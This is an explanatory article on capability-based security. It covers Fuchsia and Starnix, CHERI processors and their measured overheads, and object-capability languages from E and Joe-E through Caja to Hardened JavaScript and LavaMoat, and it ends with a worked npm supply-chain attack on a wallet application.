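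In January 2023 Google dismissed about 6 per cent of its workforce. Fuchsia lost at least 16 per cent of its roughly 400 staff, according to the New York Times, and 9to5Google's *Google’s Fuchsia and Area 120 see significant cuts in layoffs* corroborated the figure. That July, 9to5Google's *Google abandons work to move Assistant smart speakers to Fuchsia* (2023) reported that the speaker project had ended. The developers had marked the speaker hardware as unsupported and removed its code. Chrome Unboxed found no clear explanation for the decision.

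Google then ended its work on Chrome for Fuchsia. OSnews reproduces a report that, according to a code change, the browser on Fuchsia "won't be maintained". The developers had also replaced their "workstation" version of Fuchsia with a "workbench" for testing, which they did not intend to ship to users or base a product on. 9to5Google concluded that Google had no plans for a desktop or mobile device running directly on Fuchsia in the foreseeable future. The Nest Hubs would continue to receive updates.

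GoogleWatchBlog's German-language post *Fuchsia ist wieder da!* (2026) reported in March that Fuchsia remained in use only on older smart displays, though Google still maintained it. The post cites no statement from Google, so it is limited evidence about current products. Development continues, and Google's release notes for versions F30 (April 2026) and F31 (July 2026) both list extensive work on the kernel, drivers, networking and capability routing.

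Some of the July changes would make little sense for a Nest Hub, which runs on mains power. Fuchsia now records when a drained battery causes a shutdown, and developers can trigger a crash report by pressing a side button five times. Google is therefore probably developing Fuchsia for portable hardware, but these changes do not show that it will sell any.

### Linux programs on Starnix

Google's developers at first moved software to Fuchsia by recompiling it against POSIX Lite, a library that provides the parts of the Unix interface compatible with capabilities. It omits `kill`, for example, because that call lets a program name any process by number. Developers had to replace calls to it with a Fuchsia call that takes a handle.

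This worked when Google had the source code, but Android apps often include compiled Linux code that Google cannot change. Fuchsia's *RFC-0082* (2021) therefore proposed Starnix, which runs unmodified Linux programs by imitating the Linux kernel. Starnix's designers preferred this to running Linux in a virtual machine because a second kernel would bring its own scheduler and drivers, making the programs harder to integrate with the rest of Fuchsia.

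When a Linux program writes to a file, Starnix intercepts the system call, looks up the program's file descriptor, and usually sends the data through a Fuchsia channel to the service that holds the file. According to Fuchsia's *Starnix glossary*, the Linux code runs in a "restricted mode", in which it cannot use handles or read Starnix's memory. Starnix uses the handles on the program's behalf.

Linux programs expect shared names and user identities, so Starnix has to recreate them:

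| Action | Native component | Linux program on Starnix |
|---|---|---|
| Open a file | Looks in the namespace its parent approved | Gives a path in a file system shared with other programs |
| End another process | Presents a handle with the right to do so | Gives a process number, and Starnix decides whether to allow it |
| Receive a system service | Gets it through its own manifest | Relies on capabilities that Starnix or the container received |

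A Starnix container is a whole Linux environment, with its own first process and many others started from it, and Fuchsia treats it as a component. Fuchsia's *Routing Capabilities* tells developers to give a capability to the container if only some Linux environments need it, and to Starnix itself if nearly all do.

Capabilities therefore limit what the container can reach but do not separate the programs inside it. Starnix separates them by user and group IDs, as Linux does. Starnix also risks becoming a confused deputy, because it holds handles with more authority than any one program should have and acts on names that programs supply. The original proposal called for a detailed security evaluation of these checks and for using the programming language Rust, partly to reduce the risk of a program taking over Starnix.

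Developers who need stronger isolation between two Linux programs can put them in separate containers. This restores a capability boundary between the programs but doesn't add one inside either of them. KeyNIX, which ran Unix programs on KeyKOS, involved a similar trade-off.

### Why outside applications did not follow

Fuchsia's native programmers work with capabilities. They write manifests, and a program that needs another service must request it explicitly. But on the Nest Hub, Google controlled the operating system, the main applications and the updates, so it could change them all together. It never had to persuade a large group of independent developers to change their software too.

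The framework also suited Google's products at the time. *Original Principles* notes that they needed little configuration while running, but that this might change if Fuchsia supported workstations or software from other companies. The designers had done little to accommodate programs written in the traditional way, probably on purpose. Starnix later addressed compatibility, but a developer whose Linux program already runs on Starnix has little reason to rewrite it as a native component.

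No report attributes the cancellations to a fault in capabilities or in Zircon's performance. A lack of applications and a weak commercial case are more plausible explanations, since a new laptop or phone system would have had to compete with Google's existing ones. In September 2025 Sameer Samat, who leads Android at Google, said the company was rebuilding ChromeOS on Android's technology. BGR's *Android's Next Big Evolution 'Aluminium' Isn't Coming Soon (And It's Clear Why)* reports that this system will let people use Android apps on their laptops, and that Google's court filings put its wide release in 2028.

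## CHERI processors

Fuchsia's handles control what a program can reach outside its own process, but they don't stop a bug from overwriting the program's own data. CHERI (Capability Hardware Enhanced RISC Instructions) works within the process by turning the program's pointers into capabilities that the processor checks. The University of Cambridge and SRI International started the project around 2010 with DARPA funding. By 2026 companies were licensing CHERI processor designs and had made the first commercial chips, but CHERI had not reached phones, laptops or servers.

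### A pointer with limits

On an ordinary processor, a pointer is a number giving a memory address, and a program can set it to any value. A CHERI capability also contains an address, but adds the lowest and highest addresses that the program may reach through it, and permissions such as reading, writing and executing. On current 64-bit designs, a capability is 128 bits long, twice the length of an ordinary pointer. An extra bit, the tag, shows whether the capability is valid. As on the System/38, the hardware clears the tag if an ordinary instruction overwrites any part of the capability.

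*CHERI with a Linux on top* (Edge, 2025) reports a talk by Carl Shaw of Codasip, which designs CHERI processors. Shaw explained that a program can create a capability only from another valid one, and the new one can never allow more than the original. When the machine starts, the first software receives a capability for all of memory, and everything else gets a portion derived from it. The processor enforces these rules on machine code from any source, whereas IBM i's protection depends on its translator. CHERI also avoids the table lookups that slowed the Intel 432, because it keeps the limits and permissions in the same register as the address.

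The first CHERI capabilities were 256 bits long because they stored their limits in full. Later designs compress the limits into a format similar to scientific notation, which is less precise for larger regions. Memory allocators must therefore pad some large objects so that a capability for one does not cover part of its neighbour.

### Memory safety within a program

Consider a server written in C that stores a visitor's name in a 32-byte buffer, with a flag that marks administrators just after it in memory. An attacker sends a 40-byte name, and the server forgets to check its length:

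1. When the server requested the buffer, the allocator returned a capability limited to those 32 bytes.
2. The server copies the name into the buffer one byte at a time. For each byte, the processor checks the capability's tag, its permission to write and whether the address is within its limits.
3. The 33rd byte falls outside the limits. The processor refuses to store it and raises an exception, which normally stops the program.

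On an ordinary processor, the extra bytes could overwrite the flag and make the attacker an administrator. With CHERI, the attacker can crash the server but not change the flag.

The result would differ if the buffer and the flag were fields of one structure. By default, CHERI compilers let a pointer to one field reach the whole structure, because some existing programs depend on this. Programmers can turn on narrower limits. Meignan--Masson, Fink and colleagues (2026), in *Should Your Database Systems Use Hardware-Assisted Memory Safety Extensions in Production?*, found that these limits caused no measurable slowdown in their small tests.

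A capability's limits alone do not stop a program from using memory after freeing it. The old capability remains valid, even though the allocator may have given the memory to another part of the program. CheriBSD, the CHERI version of FreeBSD, solves this by revocation. It keeps freed memory out of use until it has found the capabilities that still refer to that memory and cleared their tags. It can find them because tags distinguish capabilities from ordinary numbers.

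CHERI avoids the extra step that Redell's forwarders add to each access, but the system has to search memory instead, as the reader wahern pointed out in the comments on Edge's article. *PICASSO* (2026) put the overhead of CheriBSD's method at 11 per cent on a standard set of programs, and reduced it to 5 per cent with a modified processor.

### Isolation between parts of a program

Memory safety does not protect a program from a malicious library that it runs, but CHERI can also confine the library to a compartment, meaning code that can access only the memory its capabilities cover. CHERIoT, a version of CHERI that Microsoft developed for small embedded devices, builds whole systems from compartments.

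Calls between compartments rely on sealed capabilities. A program can store a sealed capability and pass it on, but cannot use or alter what it refers to until code with the right authority unseals it. On CHERIoT, an application can add a message to a queue that another compartment manages, as follows:

1. The queue compartment creates the queue, seals a capability for it and gives the sealed capability to the application.
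2. The application calls the compartment's "send" function, passing the sealed capability and a read-only capability for the message. A second sealed capability identifies the function, and only a small trusted routine called the switcher can unseal it.
3. The switcher clears unused registers and hides the application's part of the stack, then starts the function. The queue compartment therefore receives no capabilities by accident. On the Plessey System 250, programmers had to clear the registers themselves.
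4. The queue compartment unseals the capability for the queue, adds the message and returns through the switcher.

CHERIoT Platform's *Why does CHERIoT have compartments and libraries?* (2026) explains that this design also isolates queues from one another. The compartment stores no mutable data of its own, so an attacker who took it over through one queue could not read or alter another.

Some code doesn't need its own compartment. The function `memcpy`, which copies memory, has no data to protect, and a program is unlikely to work at all if `memcpy` is malicious. CHERIoT therefore puts it in a shared library, which runs with its caller's authority and can be called without going through the switcher.

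Most programs get memory safety by recompiling with few other changes. Isolation requires a programmer to decide where the boundaries go and what each side may hold, as Capsicum does. Shaw called isolation the more interesting of the two, but in 2025 his team was only beginning to work on it for Linux.

Neither use removes a program's ambient authority over files and networks. CHERI's developers call a program "pure-capability" when all its pointers are capabilities, but on CheriBSD such a program can still open files by name with its user's authority.

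### From the 2014 processor to Morello

In *The CHERI capability model* (2014), Woodruff, Watson and colleagues described an early CHERI processor that ran FreeBSD. They added 256-bit capabilities to a 64-bit MIPS design and ran it on an FPGA, a chip that engineers can reconfigure. The additions required 32 per cent more logic and lowered the maximum clock speed from 110.8 to 102.5 MHz.

The group tested four small programs that use pointers heavily. CHERI slowed them much less than CCured, a tool that inserts similar checks in software. CHERI added very little time when the data fitted in the processor's cache, but more when it didn't fit, because its wider pointers filled the cache faster. In one program, each node of a tree grew from 24 to 96 bytes. This growth supported the group's plan to move to 128-bit capabilities. The operating system still had to emulate protected calls between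 compartments, so the paper was better evidence for memory safety than for low-overhead isolation.

Arm then built Morello, a prototype with four cores running at up to 2.5 GHz, by adding CHERI to its existing Neoverse N1 processor. *Creating the Morello Technology Demonstrator* (Inskip, 2022) says Arm aimed to do this in about two and a half years. The University of Cambridge says the money came from a £187 million programme that included more than £50 million from Arm. Morello was for research, and *Biting the CHERI bullet* (2025), a study of CHERI's prospects in defence, notes that Arm made only a limited number of boards.

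Slowdowns on Morello have varied widely between programs. *CHERI Performance Enhancement for a Bytecode Interpreter* (2023) reports that a Python interpreter took 1.4 to 2 times as long in pure-capability mode, even after its programmers had adjusted it for wider pointers. But the interpreter executed only 7 to 32 per cent more instructions, and the paper attributes much of the slowdown to the compiler.

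Meignan--Masson and colleagues, at the Technical University of Munich, tested databases on Morello. They also tested Arm's Memory Tagging Extension (MTE), a simpler protection mechanism, on a commercial server. Each slowdown in the table is relative to the same database running unprotected on the same machine.

| Database | Lines of C and C++ | Lines added for CHERI | CHERI slowdown | Lines added for MTE | MTE slowdown |
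|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redis | 281,000 | 140 | 5% | 61 | 1% |
| LevelDB | 93,000 | 12 | 53% | 13 | 7% |
| SQLite | 404,000 | 35 | Not measurable | 15 | Not measurable |
| LadyBugDB | 370,000 | 55 | Negligible | 63 | 9–14% |
| DuckDB | 986,000 | Ran simple queries only | Not reported | 225 | Up to 5% on average |
| MySQL | 4,070,000 | Not ported | Not reported | 56 | Up to 6% |

Meignan--Masson and colleagues summarise CHERI's overhead as 20 to 60 per cent, but among the complete databases only LevelDB falls in that range. LevelDB keeps recent data in a structure that requires the processor to follow many pointers. Tests of individual data structures showed the same pattern. Searching and updating a B+ tree, which keeps many entries together, took 13 to 33 per cent longer, while one queue that several threads could use without locks took almost ten times as long in the worst case. CHERI's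 overhead on Morello therefore depends heavily on how a program arranges its data.

CHERI's developers reply that Morello is a poor guide to later processors. *Initial measured performance results on Morello and ABI variations*, from Cambridge's CTSRD-CHERI project, compares the original chip design with modified versions on an FPGA to find out which overheads better hardware could remove. The project describes Morello as a first attempt based on an existing processor, with immature compilers. This explanation is reasonable, and the Python results partly support it, but it does not show how fast a mature processor would be.

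Codasip has published more encouraging figures for its X730, a newer design. Shaw said it needed less than 5 per cent more chip area than the same processor without CHERI, reached the same clock speed and ran CHERI code less than 5 per cent slower. Comparing two versions of one processor is a good method, but these are the designer's own results, and Edge's report does not name the test programs.

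### How many attacks it would stop

Microsoft's security team estimated that CHERI would reliably have stopped more than 67 per cent of the past Microsoft vulnerabilities it studied. Capabilities Limited, in a separate analysis of open-source desktop software, estimated 74 per cent. *Arm releases experimental CHERI-enabled Morello board*, a post on the Cambridge security blog Light Blue Touchpaper, reports both estimates and says that they still needed testing on real hardware.

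Meignan--Masson and colleagues did a limited test of this kind by reproducing common types of memory error 200 times each. CHERI caught every buffer overflow and every read or write outside an object's limits. It caught the use of freed memory only with revocation, which CheriBSD provides but Linux on Morello does not. It did not catch programs reading memory before storing anything in it. CHERI also cannot detect mistakes in a program's logic, such as granting a valid request to the wrong user.

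These results show that the mechanism works on the errors it targets, but they cannot confirm Microsoft's percentage, which depends on how common each type of error is. Shaw cited a higher figure, 87 per cent, for serious flaws in the Linux kernel in 2022. That figure included flaws whose effects isolation could limit, so it holds only if somebody has divided the kernel into compartments.

### Changing existing code

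Programmers who ported the KDE desktop to Morello changed 0.02 per cent of its code, according to Shaw. The database ports in the table required similarly few changes. Most problems came from code that treats pointers as ordinary integers or assumes they are 8 bytes long.

Porting takes more work than the number of changed lines suggests, because a pure-capability program also needs a compatible version of every library it uses. The Munich group could not port MySQL because they found no compatible version of OpenSSL, the encryption library it depends on. DuckDB ran only simple queries, even after they corrected several kinds of pointer error. Memory allocators, language runtimes and kernels also need more attention than ordinary applications because they manipulate pointers directly.

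Woodruff and colleagues wrote in 2014 that compulsory recompiling was "no longer acceptable for deployment", and CHERI processors can still run existing programs unchanged. A program that has not been recompiled gets no checks on its individual objects, though the system can restrict the whole program to one region of memory.

Sometimes the changes expose real bugs. When Woodruff and colleagues adapted `tcpdump`, they found many pointers that went far outside their buffers. Some of these led to memory accesses that an attacker might have exploited.

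### What companies had made by 2026

CHERI companies often announce processor designs, first chips and finished products in similar language. A design is a plan that a chipmaker can license and use in its own chip. The table separates the main commercial and development hardware.

| Name | What it is | State in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| CHERIoT Ibex | Processor design for small devices | Available to chipmakers |
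| Codasip X730 | Processor design that can run Linux | Available for licence, with an evaluation board |
| Sonata | FPGA development board based on CHERIoT | On sale to developers |
| ICENI | Microcontroller from SCI Semiconductor | First chips made and orders received |
| EnSilica's secure processor | Chip using a Codasip design | Announced |

The CHERIoT project released version 1.0 of its specification in November 2025. The instruction set had not changed since December 2024, so chipmakers could build on it with some confidence. David Chisnall, a co-founder of SCI Semiconductor, wrote in the CHERIoT Platform announcement *CHERIoT 1.0 Released!* that the company's first ICENI chips were on their way from the factory. He expected mass production to begin in the new year.

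SCI exhibited first silicon at the Embedded World trade fair in March 2026, according to Embedded Computing Design (2026). By September the company had orders worth more than £2 million and government contracts worth £7.7 million, and had raised another £5 million to speed up production, according to Tech.eu's *SCI Semiconductor raises £5M to ramp up production of memory-safe chips* (2026). The CHERI Alliance, the industry's trade body, lists ICENI as "Released" in *CHERI Products*, but in November Hackett's *SCI Semiconductor* (2026) still described the company as developing the chips.

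SCI most likely had working chips and early customers but was not yet producing chips in large numbers. None of these sources names a finished product that contains an ICENI chip. Tech.eu also calls the ICENI range the first chips based on CHERI, but Morello came earlier. The CHERI Alliance's *ICENI* makes the narrower and more plausible claim that ICENI is the first chip to implement CHERIoT.

Codasip's customers are harder to identify. EnSilica (2025) announced that it had licensed a CHERI processor from Codasip's 700 family for a security chip aimed at defence, industry, cars and aerospace. The announcement describes an embedded processor and does not name the X730, which the CHERI Alliance classes as an application processor, so it is not evidence that anybody has licensed the X730. According to *Codasip Shifts Focus to Cyber-Resilient SoCs, Divests Low-End RISC-V Business* (Cox, 2026),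 Codasip said in April 2026 that it would sell its low-end processor business and concentrate on CHERI designs and chips. This shows that Codasip is committed to CHERI, but not how many customers want it.

Both companies' designs extend RISC-V, an open instruction set that any company can implement. When CHERIoT 1.0 came out, RISC-V International was still deciding what to include in a standard CHERI version, provisionally called "Y". CHERIoT's developers plan to base version 2.0 on that standard and keep existing source code working. A common standard would let other projects share compilers and operating systems.

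CHERI Linux is less mature than CheriBSD. In August 2025 Codasip's team first ran Linux kernel 6.16 with every kernel pointer as a capability. Networking and USB worked, but the kernel did not yet pass all its tests, and the team had not adapted the standard GNU C library. Existing Linux code often stores pointers in an integer type too small for a capability, so the developers have to persuade the main Linux project to accept many small changes.

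### Rust and memory tagging

Rust is a programming language whose compiler rejects most memory errors before a program runs. It works on existing processors and does not require wider pointers, so it is an obvious choice for new software. Its disadvantage is that developers must rewrite old C and C++ code. Shaw doubted that AI tools could translate all of it reliably, and said that Rust and CHERI could work together. He also argued that no current language provides the isolation CHERI does.

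Rust and CHERI address different needs, but the case for CHERI weakens as companies replace old code with Rust. CHERI would still be valuable for isolation in a program written entirely in Rust, because the language's checks do not control which library may access which data.

Memory tagging requires fewer changes than CHERI. MTE gives each 16-byte block of memory one of 16 small tags and puts a matching tag in the pointer. The processor stops an access if the two differ. MTE's tags do not show whether a pointer is genuine, as CHERI's do, or record its limits. Programs keep their ordinary pointer size, and often only the memory allocator has to change.

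MTE has 16 possible tags, so a bad pointer has a 6.25 per cent chance of matching by accident, the rate that *MallocSan* (2026) gives. In the Munich group's tests, MTE caught 89 per cent of accesses outside an object's limits and 88 per cent of uses of freed memory. That makes it very useful for finding bugs, but an attacker who can keep trying may eventually get past it. On the Linux server the group tested, MTE also left the stack and global variables unprotected.

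MTE is more practical than CHERI for a company that wants to protect existing server software now, because the company can buy processors that support MTE. MTE is also usually faster, although LadyBugDB ran faster under CHERI. CHERI offers more certain protection and can isolate compartments, which MTE was not designed to do.

Google has also reduced memory errors without CHERI. Meignan--Masson and colleagues report that these errors fell from 76 to 24 per cent of Android's security problems between 2019 and 2024, after Google introduced other protections. CHERI's supporters therefore have to show that its extra protection justifies a new processor.

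### Memory use and the missing mass-market processor

Wider pointers increased memory use by up to 66 per cent in the Munich tests and affected Redis and LevelDB most. SQLite and LadyBugDB used almost no extra memory, because their indexes consist mainly of integers. The tags add less than 1 per cent. Shaw acknowledged that programs with many pointers would need more memory, but had no measurements for Codasip's design.

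A bank or a defence company might accept slower programs or higher memory use, but it cannot yet buy an ordinary server with CHERI. According to *MallocSan*, a user would need a new processor, an operating system that supports it and recompiled software. Chipmakers have little reason to add CHERI before customers ask for it, and software companies have little reason to port programs before the processors exist. This is why public money paid for much of Morello.

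CHERI is easier to introduce in embedded devices, because one manufacturer often chooses the chip and builds all the software, and can therefore recompile everything at once. Google had similar control over the Nest Hub when it replaced the whole operating system. SCI and EnSilica are targeting the embedded market. Success there would show that customers will pay for CHERI, but phones and servers run software from thousands of independent developers, who would still have to recompile it.

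## Object-capability languages from E to Hardened JavaScript

Even on a CHERI processor, any library in a program can normally open files and network connections with the user's authority. In an object-capability language, a library can reach them only through object references that other code has passed to it. E, an early example, was a new language, but other projects removed features from Java and JavaScript to make them follow the same rule, so that programmers could keep using a language they knew.

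### What a language has to remove

Java and JavaScript already stop ordinary code from turning a number into a reference, but both give code authority that nobody passed to it. Suppose a web server written in JavaScript uses somebody else's logging library, which should be able to add lines to one file and do nothing more. The server's developer could write:

```
import { appendFileSync } from 'node:fs';
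import { makeLogger } from 'some-logger';

const logFile = Object.freeze({
  append(line) {
    appendFileSync('/var/log/server.log', line + '\n');
  }
});

const logger = makeLogger(logFile);
logger.warn('Disk almost full');
```

The library receives `logFile` instead of the file system. It can add a line by calling `append`, but `logFile` has no function for reading the log, erasing it or opening another file. `Object.freeze` stops the library from replacing `append` with a function of its own.

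In ordinary JavaScript, a malicious library could easily get around this arrangement. An object-capability language has to remove several sources of authority:

- A library can import `node:fs` itself and then use any file that the server can. Importing a module must therefore give no access to the outside world unless somebody has granted it.
- A library can change objects that the whole program shares. All JavaScript arrays, for instance, inherit their functions from one object, and a library that replaces one of those functions can see data from other parts of the program. A shared variable is also dangerous if it contains a capability, because any code can take it. Global state must therefore be immutable.
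- Some languages have reflection, which lets a program inspect and manipulate its own structure. Mettler, Wagner and Close (2010), in *Joe-E*, give the example of a Java log that keeps its text in a private field and has one public function, for adding entries. Java's reflection can ignore the word "private", so any code with a reference to the log could fetch the text and erase it.

Once the language removes these, a reviewer can read the definition of `logFile` to confirm that the library only adds to the log. Otherwise the reviewer would also have to read the library and every package it uses.

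The library can still write false entries or fill the disk. It can also loop forever, because these languages generally limit which objects code can reach but not how much processor time or memory it uses.

### E and taming

E came out of work in the 1990s at Electric Communities, a company that built online virtual worlds. Mark Miller, its main designer, later co-wrote *Capability Myths Demolished*. CapDesk, an experimental desktop written in E, started each application without access to the user's files. When the user picked a file in a dialogue, the application received a capability for that file alone, much as with Apple's powerbox.

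The company Combex used the same ideas in the DarpaBrowser, a web browser that confined the component for displaying pages in case the component's author was malicious. David Wagner and Dean Tribble reviewed the browser's security in 2002. E's developers chose which functions in Java's standard libraries E programs could use, a process called taming. According to Mettler and colleagues, the review found that the developers had mistakenly approved a number of functions that broke the capability rules.

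Java's `File` objects show why taming is difficult. A program with a `File` for one document should be able to reach only that document. But `getParentFile()` returns the directory above, so the program could call it repeatedly and reach the whole file system. Unix directory descriptors have the same problem with "..". Another Java function opens a named file inside a given directory, but if the caller supplies no directory, Java treats the name as a full path and can open any file on the machine.

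Wagner and his colleagues faced the same task when they designed Joe-E. They left out `getParentFile()` and wrapped the other function so that it rejects a missing directory. They checked each function before approving it, but still called taming a substantial weakness, because one mistake could undermine the whole language.

### Joe-E and code review

Every Joe-E program is a valid Java program. A checker rejects source code outside the permitted subset of Java, so Joe-E needs no special compiler and adds few runtime checks. Joe-E bans functions written in other languages, which could forge references, and requires all global variables to be immutable.

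One of Joe-E's less obvious rules requires exceptions, Java's way of reporting problems, to be immutable, which prevents them from carrying capabilities. Without this rule, a payment module might pass a capability for a bank account to a helper, which could then throw an exception with the capability inside. If the payment module did not catch the exception, the module's caller could catch it and take the capability out. A reviewer could not see this leak by reading the payment module.

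Joe-E also stops programs from continuing after serious errors, such as running out of memory. Otherwise, a malicious caller could cause such an error while another object was halfway through an update, then exploit the inconsistent state. Joe-E therefore bans Java's common `finally` keyword, which runs clean-up code even after an error. Mettler and colleagues said the ban caused no serious problems in their own programs.

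Java's type system can make a reviewer's job easier. For example, a picture viewer might accept plug-ins that decode new image formats. If the interface lets a plug-in receive only bytes, return only bytes and store nothing that can change, a malicious plug-in cannot use the network or leak one picture into another. The worst it can do to the result is return the wrong picture. The reviewer learns this from the interface without reading any plug-in. (Scala's later capture checking takes the idea further by recording in a value's type which capabilities it may hold.)

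The main test of Joe-E was Waterken, a server that runs web applications from people who do not trust one another. It contained about 13,000 lines of Joe-E and 4,000 of ordinary Java. After each request, Waterken had to save either all of its changes or none. If it saved the deposit but not the withdrawal in a transfer between two accounts, a malicious client could create money.

Waterken found the changes by following references from the objects the request had used. This worked only because Joe-E applications had no hidden global variables that could hold other changes. The checker also confirmed that code using the storage component could not keep a stored object and alter it later, so reviewers did not have to search all that code for this fault.

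Mettler and colleagues report that this kind of reasoning helped reviewers concentrate on a small part of the code at a time. They base this on their own experience with software that Close had developed. They did not compare reviewers of Joe-E with reviewers of ordinary Java, so the paper does not establish that Joe-E helps people find more flaws or work faster. The Waterken example is still useful evidence because it identifies specific properties that a reviewer can check without reading the whole program.

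Joe-E offered little help with existing software because most Java code would not pass its checker. Any ordinary Java in a program still needed a full review, since it could break Joe-E's rules. Programmers also needed training in capability design. Mettler and colleagues suggested that an expert could set the boundaries between modules and less specialised programmers could write the modules themselves.

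### How Caja rewrote JavaScript

Miller joined Google when websites were starting to embed "gadgets", small programs written by other people. A script placed directly in a web page normally gets all the page's authority, so a malicious gadget in a mail page could read the user's messages.

One of Miller's collaborators explains in *Google Caja* that he became interested in capabilities while designing a system in which a user could drag a business onto a map. With access control lists, he could not tell whether this should change the map's list, the business's list or both. With capabilities, dragging the business passes the map a reference to it.

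They and others built Caja, which made a gadget safer before the page ran it by filtering its HTML and CSS and rewriting its JavaScript. Caja added checks where it could not determine in advance whether an operation was safe. It produced a single function that referred to nothing outside itself, so the function could use only what the page passed to it, such as an object representing one area of the screen. The page and the gadget could then call each other's functions and exchange objects directly.

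Yahoo adopted Caja in 2008 for My Yahoo! and Yahoo! Mail. In *Some Thoughts Regarding Caja* (2008), a developer whom Yahoo had recently laid off welcomed the company's decision to open these sites to outside programmers. Ben Laurie, who worked on Caja, wrote in a post reproduced in Willison's *Posts tagged caja* that the language had suddenly gained 275 million users and was probably the most widely used capability language ever.

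That figure is the audience of Yahoo's sites, not the number of people who used a gadget. It also doesn't show that many programmers were working with capabilities, because Google's project page told them that gadgets written in ordinary JavaScript would "probably work right away" and encouraged them to write that way. Google itself used Caja in Google Sites and in Apps Script, its tool for extending products such as Docs. The team also showed Caja running active content inside Google Wave, but Google cancelled Wave two days later.

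### Why Google retired Caja

Improvements in browsers gradually reduced the need for Caja. ECMAScript 5, the 2009 version of the JavaScript standard, added a strict mode that disabled some unsafe features. It also added `Object.freeze`, which Miller's collaborator credits to Miller's work on the standards committee. These additions let Caja leave some protection to the browser. Google's *Enum SandboxMode* shows the change in Apps Script. Until February 2014, scripts ran by default in a mode that imitated ECMAScript 5 for older browsers. A newer Caja mode used the browser's own strict mode.

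In December 2014 Google announced a mode that did not use Caja. It put each script in an iframe, an embedded page that the browser isolates from the main page. Gupta (2015), in *Google Apps Script*, told developers that this made interfaces faster and let them choose from more JavaScript libraries. Google shut down the older of its two Caja modes in December 2015 and the newer one in July 2016.

Isolated frames lack some of what Caja offered, because they exchange messages with the page instead of sharing objects with it. Bombach (2016), in *Can Caja still be used in production?*, wanted to put students' widgets on a busy front page without filling it with frames. He had heard that Google was maintaining Caja but adding no features, and asked whether it was still suitable.

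Caja also had security flaws, several of them because Caja and the browser interpreted the same text differently. SecurityWeek reports that the researcher Bentkowski disguised a forbidden name so that Caja missed it, which could have let an attacker put a malicious script in a Google Docs document. Google's fix, two weeks later, didn't cover another way of disguising the name. Google corrected that too, but forgot to update a copy of Caja on its site for developers. *Caja Security Advisory 2019-06-06* (Reid, 2019) describes a similar flaw in HTML. Caja renamed forbidden elements to make them harmless, but for some elements the new name changed how the browser read the contents, which let unfiltered HTML through.

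Caja also depended on the browser's JavaScript engine and on a fixed set of language features. In 2015 a Firefox bug allowed code to add properties to objects that Caja had closed to additions, according to Mozilla's *Caja Compiler JavaScript sandbox bypass*. Two years later, browsers added new ways to run code from a string, which Caja did not recognise. Reid (2017) warned in *Caja Security Advisory 2017-11-14* that a gadget could use them to escape the sandbox completely. His fix made Caja parse and rewrite all code, even in the mode that relied on the browser's strict mode.

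In January 2021 Google archived Caja, explaining that nobody had actively kept it up to date with web security research and that people inside and outside the company had reported several vulnerabilities. Google recommended its Closure tools for sanitizing HTML and CSS. Apps Script had already dropped Caja for frames years earlier because of speed and compatibility. Browser makers also maintained the isolation of frames themselves, whereas Caja's developers had to respond to every relevant change in every browser.

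### Hardened JavaScript step by step

Miller continued the work at Agoric, a company that runs smart contracts, which are programs that manage assets on a blockchain. The result is Secure ECMAScript (SES), also called Hardened JavaScript. It restricts the environment in which code runs and needs much less rewriting than Caja did. The server from the earlier example could use it as follows:

1. The developer calls `lockdown()` before running any outside code. This freezes the built-in objects that all code shares, so the logging library can no longer replace a function that other code's arrays use.
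2. The developer calls `harden(logFile)`. `Object.freeze` protects only the object itself, but `harden` also freezes everything that code can reach by following the object's properties.
3. The developer creates a `Compartment` for the library. In Hardened JavaScript, a compartment is an environment with its own global variables, unlike a CHERI compartment, which the processor enforces. It contains the frozen built-in objects but no network, file system or web page unless the developer adds them.
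4. The developer loads the library in the compartment and passes `logFile` to its `makeLogger` function.

The library can no longer import `node:fs`, because the developer did not supply that module. The library and the server can still call each other directly and share objects, as under Caja. They also share a thread, so an infinite loop in the library stops the server.

Locking the built-in objects breaks some existing packages. Some older packages deliberately add functions to these objects, which `lockdown()` prevents. Others use ordinary assignment to give their own objects a function such as `toString`. JavaScript rejects the assignment if the inherited version is frozen, even though the assignment would not change that version. SES includes a workaround for common cases.

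Early versions of SES could run only scripts, so developers first had to combine an application's modules into one file. Agoric's *Securing JavaScript Modules* announced that version 0.8.0 supported standard modules directly and that support for the older CommonJS format would follow.

Standardisation has gone slowly. `Object.freeze` is part of the language, but applications get `lockdown`, `harden` and `Compartment` from a library. By 2025 the compartments proposal had reached only Stage 1 at TC39, the committee that standardises JavaScript, meaning that TC39 had agreed to explore the idea. Moddable's XS, a JavaScript engine for small devices, supports compartments natively, but the main browsers do not.

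### LavaMoat's package policies

JavaScript developers build applications from packages on npm, a public registry. A cryptocurrency wallet may contain thousands of them. Each package runs with the wallet's full authority, including access to the private keys that control the user's money, as Monperrus (2025) points out in *Software Supply Chain Security of Web3*. An attacker who takes over any one package maintainer's account can therefore try to rob every user of the wallet.

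MetaMask, which makes a widely used wallet, created LavaMoat to reduce this risk. LavaMoat uses SES to isolate the packages and follows a policy file that lists what each may use. In *How to survive supply-chain attacks*, Obici shows an entry that lets a package of Ethereum utilities print warnings, contact the network through the browser's `fetch` function and load two other packages.

LavaMoat can generate these entries from the packages' code, so developers do not have to write them by hand. It identifies each package by its name and its place in the application's dependency tree, so a package cannot obtain another's permissions just by copying its name.

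The policy limits which functions a package can use but usually not how it uses them. The Ethereum package may contact any server through `fetch`, just as a process that Landlock limits to port 443 may contact any host. A developer could instead write an object that contacts one server and pass the package only that object, as the `logFile` example does for a file, but somebody would then have to change the package to accept it. LavaMoat avoids this work by granting broad functions under their usual names, so package authors do not need to learn about capabilities.

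### A compromised package in a wallet application

In September 2025 an attacker published malicious versions of several popular npm packages, including chalk, which adds colour to terminal text. The malicious code looked for a cryptocurrency wallet in the browser. It then replaced addresses in network responses and transactions with the attacker's own, choosing ones that resembled the originals so users would be less likely to notice.

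Obici describes what happens if a web application for sending cryptocurrency includes chalk and uses LavaMoat. The developer generated the policy from chalk's last safe version, 5.6.0, which needed only two pieces of information about the browser:

```
"chalk": {
  "globals": {
    "navigator.userAgent": true,
    "navigator.userAgentData": true
  }
}
```

1. The developer rebuilds the application, and npm installs the malicious version, 5.6.1.
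2. When the application starts, LavaMoat freezes the shared objects and gives chalk only the two items in its policy.
3. The malicious code tries to replace `fetch` with its own version, so that it can alter network responses. JavaScript reports an error because LavaMoat has closed the object that contains `fetch` to changes.
4. The code also needs `window.ethereum`, the object through which web pages talk to the user's wallet. The policy does not list it, so the code cannot intercept transactions.

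But if the developer regenerated the policy after installing version 5.6.1, LavaMoat would find that chalk used `fetch` and the wallet, and could add both to the policy. The developer would have to notice that a package for colouring text now used them.

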